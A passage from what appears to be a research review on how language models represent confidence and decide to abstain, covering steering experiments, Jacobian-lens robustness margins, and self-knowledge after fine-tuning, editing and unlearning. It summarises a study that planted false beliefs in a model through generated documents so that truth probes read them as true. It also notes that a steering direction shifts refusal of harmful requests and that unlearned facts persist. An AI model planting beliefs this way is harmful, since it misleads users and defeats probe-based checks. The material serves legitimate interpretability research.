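The researchers measured two changes under steering. The first was how much probability moved from abstaining to the best real option, compared with the same question without steering. The second was a change in the decision rule, or how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best real option. They estimated this second change by fitting separate curves to the decisions with and without steering. The shift in probability accounted for 67% of steering's total effect and the change in the rule for 26%. After adjusting for difficulty,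 the first figure was about 71%. They conclude that steering mainly changes the model's confidence and mostly leaves its decision rule alone.

The first result is close to true by definition. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever *m* was negative. The first step is simply the change in *m*, which means that

$$\text{Gemma abstains} \iff m_{\text{unsteered}} + \Delta m < 0.$$

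Anything that changes the decision has to change the margin. If a direction only made the model more inclined to write "5", the abstention option, it would also have lowered the total probability of the real options, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the analysis would have counted this as a change in confidence. A better test would measure whether steering changes how the model divides probability among the four real options, with abstention left out. The researchers made this adjustment when they compared Phases 1 and 2, but not in the mediation analysis.

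### Whether the direction encodes confidence or the choice

The steering direction has the same problem because the margin used to construct it includes the probability of abstaining. In the high-margin group, the average probabilities were 0.64 for the chosen answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-margin group, they were 0.29 and 0.27, so the model had come close to abstaining. The direction may therefore partly encode the choice between answering and abstaining.

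The researchers defend their choice on the grounds that a steering direction should come from the setting where it will be used. Only Phase 2 offers the option to abstain, so they argue that its activations contain the confidence signal that guides the decision. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so neither group contained an abstention or a wrong answer. This method is a reasonable way to find a direction that works, and using only correct answers prevents the direction from simply separating right answers from wrong ones. But the two groups also differ in how strongly Gemma leaned towards abstaining, so the method can't separate confidence from that leaning.

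Kumaran's follow-up avoids most of this problem. He built two directions for Gemma 4 from activations recorded just after the answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. One contrasted high with low stated confidence, and the other high with low output probability. He then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. Steering towards low confidence with the rest of the stated-confidence direction still made the model abstain more often, and steering with the rest of the output-probability direction also changed how often it abstained. So a direction built without an abstention option can influence whether the model abstains.

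In this experiment, steering towards high stated confidence had only a small effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained even without steering. The added vector was 12% as long as the activation, and Kumaran compared its effect with no steering rather than with random vectors of the same length. Adding a vector of that length might make a model more cautious just by disturbing its activations, whatever the vector's direction. The original experiment is less open to this objection because steering in opposite directions had large and opposite effects.

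A direction that changes how often a model abstains could also control a general tendency to decline. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions beyond a model's knowledge and harmful requests. Steering with a direction from one category also changed abstention in the others, so the directions have something in common. Refusals triggered by unfamiliar names may depend on the same tendency. Increasing this tendency will produce more abstentions even if the model is no less sure of its answer.

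Inserting text into a model's reasoning can have an effect similar to steering. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt and recorded whether the model solved the problem itself or delegated it to a tool. Doubt led to more delegation than confidence did in all 18 combinations of open model and task, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. But as with steering in Gemma, the models became little better at choosing when to delegate. Which decisions changed had little to do with whether the model could have solved the problem unaided, and the share of well-targeted changes was only 2 points higher than random selection would have given.

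### Following a stated threshold

Phase 4 used the same questions with a different rule. The prompt told the model to rate its chance of being right without writing the number down, answer if the rating was above a threshold, and otherwise write "5" to ask a better-informed model for help. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and Phase 1 confidence and the threshold had about equally strong effects on its decisions.

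Each model's behaviour can be summed up by the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, given its confidence:

$$T^* = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times c.$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. If it was 80% confident, it would answer at any threshold below 80%. GPT-4o had a shift of −97.6 and a scale of 1.80, which put its switching point at 46%. The switching point was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. All four were more cautious at this level of confidence than the instruction required. (This assumes that the silent rating matches the scaled output probability, which nobody could check.)

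Each 10-point rise in the threshold increased GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 percentage points, or about 11 points over the whole range. At a threshold of 90%, a model with calibrated confidence that followed the instruction would be right on at least 90% of the questions it answered.

Gemma's result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions. For the main experiment, the researchers chose the paraphrase that produced the most abstentions at that threshold.

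Choosing the prompt this way almost guarantees a strong effect of the threshold, so the Phase 4 results show that Gemma can follow such an instruction, not that it usually does. The selection matters less for the finding that Phase 1 confidence also predicted the decision, because the researchers didn't choose the prompt for that. In Gemma, though, adding confidence to the threshold raised the pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368.

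### One signal for several behaviours

If a model has a general representation of uncertainty, the same direction should affect its answers, its stated confidence and its decisions to delegate a question. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tests this in a larger open model. The experimenters found directions in the residual stream that tracked the uncertainty in the model's logits when it answered factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other question sets, to stated confidence and to delegation, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated.

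This design avoids the main objection to the Gemma experiment because the directions came from ordinary question answering rather than from a choice about whether to answer. Ablating the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The paper concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence matched the uncertainty of its answers better than chance even before task-specific training. Training the model only on whether to answer or delegate also improved this match, which suggests that the two behaviours have something in common. But the measure doesn't take into account whether the answers are correct, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer would score well by reporting high confidence.

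The Gemma results suggest that each behaviour depends on more than any signal they share. In Gemma 4, the directions for stated confidence and output probability had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that Kumaran steered. In Gemma 3, it was about 0.80 at layer 32, although the correlation between the two measures was only 0.37. Each direction was a difference between averages, and such differences can be similar even when the underlying signals are weakly related, as in the two-feature example. The better evidence for separate signals is that adding either measure to a regression that already contained the other improved predictions of abstention.

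## Whether the internal signal changes when the model is taught new facts

Teaching a model new facts is the most direct way to tell whether an internal signal tracks knowledge or question difficulty. The questions stay as hard as before for other models, so only a signal of knowledge should rise. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained an article with the answer, but the model was using that text and had not learned anything. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, by Komanduri and colleagues, reports a stricter test, which changes the weights of the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

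### The smallest push that changes an answer

The signal in this experiment is the causal robustness margin, the smallest shift in a model's activations that changes its answer. The size of that shift depends on its direction, which Komanduri and colleagues chose with the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

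The logit lens reads a middle layer as if the remaining layers did nothing, whereas the Jacobian lens first estimates what they do. If a small change δ to the vector at layer ℓ changes the final layer's vector by about *K*δ, the matrix *K* is called a Jacobian. It is different for every prompt and position, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, over the positions *t* in each, and over the same and later positions *t*′ where the effect appears:

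$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

The lens gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the middle-layer lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lens also gives each word *w* a direction at each layer, $v = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the word's row in $W_U$. Ignoring normalisation, this direction raises the word's logit most on average.

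To find the margin, Komanduri and colleagues read the top word at the prompt's last token in each of the last ten layers, and took the word that came top most often. They then steered all ten layers along that word's direction,

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\|h_\ell\|}{\|v_\ell\|}\,v_\ell,$$

trying both signs of α and raising its size from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01. They stopped when the answer changed. A margin of 0.15 therefore means that the answer survived until the added vector was 15% as long as the activation.

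An answer that resists this push might still change under a different push. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. The paper shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, persist over later tokens and are similar in different contexts.

The choice of layers also affects what the margin measures. Barez and colleagues report that the lens is most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which it mostly shows the coming output. The last ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers start about 70% of the way through and run to the end, so the margin may partly measure the gap between the two highest output logits, which output probability already reflects.

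### Margins for right and wrong answers

Komanduri and colleagues measured margins on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and on 1,000 questions from each of four other sets. SciQ contains science questions, which they asked without the answer options, and MedQA has multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each cell shows the average margin for right answers, then for wrong answers, with the AUROC in brackets.

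| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.151, 0.047 (0.74) | 0.086, 0.033 (0.75) | 0.096, 0.026 (0.71) |
| PopQA | 0.127, 0.043 (0.67) | 0.092, 0.032 (0.74) | 0.077, 0.019 (0.70) |
| SciQ | 0.112, 0.045 (0.69) | 0.076, 0.038 (0.67) | 0.071, 0.033 (0.65) |
| MedQA | 0.058, 0.032 (0.71) | 0.093, 0.069 (0.62) | 0.099, 0.077 (0.56) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.182, 0.137 (0.58) | 0.163, 0.128 (0.58) | 0.148, 0.112 (0.57) |

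Correct answers had larger margins than wrong ones in all 15 combinations. But a simple score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens had a higher AUROC than the margin in 11 of them. Finding a margin can also take up to 100 extra runs per question. Adding the margin to sampling agreement improved the AUROC in every combination, for example from 0.653 to 0.752 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Adding it to the token-probability score helped less, and on MedQA it lowered the AUROC for all three models.

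The rule for deciding whether an answer had changed may have inflated some of these differences. On the short-answer sets, Komanduri and colleagues used exact matching and lists of accepted names. A right answer that switches from "USA" to "United States" can match the list and count as unchanged, but wrong answers have no such list, so a rewording might count as a change. On TriviaQA, PopQA and SciQ, the average margin was 2.0 to 4.1 times as large for right answers as for wrong ones. It was only 1.3 to 1.8 times as large on MedQA, where the answer is one of the given options, and on TruthfulQA, where another model judged whether the meaning had changed. The sets also differ in other ways, so the matching rule may not be the cause.

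TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, and the models' wrong answers to them were hard to change. Llama's wrong answers had an average margin of 0.137, larger than the averages for its right answers on PopQA, SciQ and MedQA. TruthfulQA used a different matching rule, so comparisons with the other datasets are rough, but its low AUROCs don't depend on those comparisons. A falsehood that a model learned from its training text can evidently be almost as robust as a fact.

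### Teaching facts from Wikipedia

The teaching experiment used Wikipedia passages about the obscure subjects in PopQA. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, split each passage into single-sentence facts, removed duplicates and wrote five paraphrases of each fact. Komanduri and colleagues used each paraphrase as the answer to a general request, such as one for a fact about the subject. This produced about 116,000 training examples from roughly 23,000 facts. They added 10,000 unrelated examples to preserve the models' ability to follow instructions, then trained on the whole set twice using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

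They tested 928 PopQA questions about the subjects in the training text and 915 about subjects they had left out.

| Model | Accuracy, taught | Margin, taught | Accuracy, untaught | Margin, untaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11.1% → 55.4% | 0.042 → 0.060 | 11.4% → 10.3% | 0.043 → 0.037 |
| Qwen | 4.0% → 32.8% | 0.031 → 0.049 | 5.1% → 6.1% | 0.030 → 0.046 |
| Gemma | 6.1% → 43.0% | 0.012 → 0.019 | 6.2% → 7.2% | 0.015 → 0.013 |

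In Llama and Gemma, the margin rose only for the taught subjects, as it should if it tracks knowledge. In Qwen, it rose almost as much for the untaught subjects, even though accuracy on them hardly changed.

One possible reason is that the lens no longer fitted the model. Braun and colleagues note that the average Jacobian is specific to one version of a model, and training changes the weights. Komanduri and colleagues used ready-made lenses and don't report refitting them. A less accurate direction would need a larger push to change an answer, which would raise the margin on every question. Training may also have made Qwen more confident in its guesses. *SEAT* (2025) reports that ordinary training on new facts can make a model invent answers about things it was never taught, where before it would have answered that it didn't know.

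Splitting the questions by outcome gives a closer view. The numbers in brackets are the numbers of questions.

| Group | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, newly right | 0.040 → 0.072 (427) | 0.029 → 0.063 (272) | 0.011 → 0.020 (348) |
| Taught, still wrong | 0.040 → 0.036 (398) | 0.030 → 0.040 (619) | 0.011 → 0.015 (523) |
| Taught, right both times | 0.063 → 0.111 (87) | 0.073 → 0.115 (32) | 0.031 → 0.033 (51) |
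| Untaught, newly right | 0.032 → 0.042 (32) | 0.029 → 0.058 (20) | 0.010 → 0.011 (21) |
| Untaught, still wrong | 0.039 → 0.033 (779) | 0.029 → 0.043 (848) | 0.012 → 0.013 (837) |
| Untaught, right both times | 0.099 → 0.086 (62) | 0.071 → 0.101 (36) | 0.058 → 0.017 (45) |

The margin of newly right answers about taught subjects rose in every model. Some of this rise comes from grouping the questions by outcome, since right answers had larger margins to begin with and may also benefit from the matching rule. The few untaught questions that became right show how large this effect might be, and subtracting their rise leaves 0.022 for Llama, 0.008 for Gemma and 0.005 for Qwen. The paper gives no error bars for these changes. Gemma's figures are also close to the method's lower limit, because the smallest push in the search was 0.01. An average of 0.011 means that more than 85% of those answers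 changed at the first step.

The clearest evidence comes from questions that Llama answered correctly both before and after training. The margin on these questions rose by 0.048 for taught subjects and fell by 0.013 for untaught ones. Neither grouping nor matching can explain this difference, because the answers were right both times. Llama could already answer these questions, so the increase suggests that the margin measures how firmly a model holds an answer, not just whether it has one.

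### Repetition and planted falsehoods

Repeating an answer in training might be enough to raise its margin. The untaught subjects control for the general effects of training, and the questions that stayed wrong control for exposure to the subject's name. In Llama, the margin on those questions fell slightly despite plenty of exposure. Neither group controls for repetition of the answer itself, because only the taught facts appeared in the training text, each several times. Controlling for repetition would require teaching some false answers in the same way. If their margins rose just as much, the margin would be tracking what the model had been taught, whether or not it was true.

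Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted falsehoods like this but measured probe readings and resistance to argument, not margins. For each false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated it as true, mixed with ordinary web text. The model then usually continued to affirm the claim, both when told that its training had included something false and during a four-turn debate with another model. Only claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were fragile.

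Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge, then applied them to the planted claims. For most kinds of claim, the probes classified the planted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter experiment, they planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any direction that separated false from true. They found one that worked for most of the false claims, but not for the most plausible ones. Even where it worked, the probe may have detected traces of the generated documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise. So a signal can change when the model is taught something, but reflect what it was taught instead of the truth.

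Training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers only partly avoids this. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models of up to about 14 billion parameters to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On topics far from the training questions, the prediction mostly followed how consistently the model chose one option. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the prediction correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too high on many questions where the model consistently picked the same wrong option. The prediction matched accuracy better than consistency only on questions close to the training data.

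### New knowledge that self-reports miss

Even if teaching a fact makes it firmer inside the network, the model may not use that change. Komanduri and colleagues measure the margin by running the model repeatedly with altered activations. In an ordinary run, the model has no record of how it would have responded to those alterations, and the experiment does not connect the margin to the model's stated confidence or its decisions to abstain.

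Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested whether a model's own reports follow what it learns. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of the question–answer pairs in FictionalQA, a set about invented events, which raised its accuracy from 1.45% to 51.64%. In a separate prompt, they asked whether it knew the answer to each question, yes or no. Their score was

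$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where the hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that got a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the others. It was 0.23 before the model learned the facts and 0.20 afterwards. The first figure rests on a few accidental matches, so the second matters more. If confidence follows two normal distributions of equal width, a *d*′ of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. The model had learned a great many answers, yet its reports hardly distinguished them from the ones it lacked.

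Park and colleagues then trained the model to assess itself, using only real trivia questions. They made copies with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on its answers and on whether its yes-or-no self-assessments matched those answers, and moved the model's weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies. On the fictional questions, *d*′ rose to 0.65, an AUROC of about 0.68, while accuracy stayed at 51%. The self-assessment training included nothing about the fictional events, so it must have taught the model to use something already in the network from learning the facts.

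That something may be familiarity with the question. Accuracy ended up close to the share of pairs that were in the training set, so the questions the model answered correctly may have been mainly those it had been trained on. A model that recognised those questions could say yes to them without checking whether it could retrieve the answer. Park and colleagues chose invented events to rule out familiarity from earlier training, but the model could still have become familiar with the questions during the new training.

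### Edited and removed facts

Knowledge editing changes a single fact without retraining the whole model. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited ten open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters so that they would, for example, give Syria as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship. They then compared accuracy with output probability on reworded prompts, counting the new answer as correct. With the two methods that worked reliably, accuracy rose by more than the probability did in most cases, so the models became less confident relative to their accuracy. The researchers suggest this happens because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is the most probable one, and nothing pushes its probability higher. They report only calibration scores, which don't show whether the probability separated successful edits from failed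 ones.

*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found that methods that edit a model's parameters consistently increased its uncertainty. Komanduri and colleagues saw the opposite when they taught facts through many paraphrases. The way a fact was taught may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues found that directly editing the weights produced shallow beliefs that collapsed when challenged, and that varied documents were important for making a claim carry over to new contexts. Lower confidence after a narrow edit may therefore be partly accurate.

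Researchers can also test the signal by removing facts. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined models after unlearning, which is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. It compared them with a model trained from the same starting point without those facts. The unlearned models gave the correct answers far lower probabilities than the never-taught model did, but they relearned the facts much faster, so some of the knowledge apparently remained. Measuring how far a model's activations had moved was also unreliable. In Qwen3, a test of this kind passed a model built so that its lower layers still held the facts.
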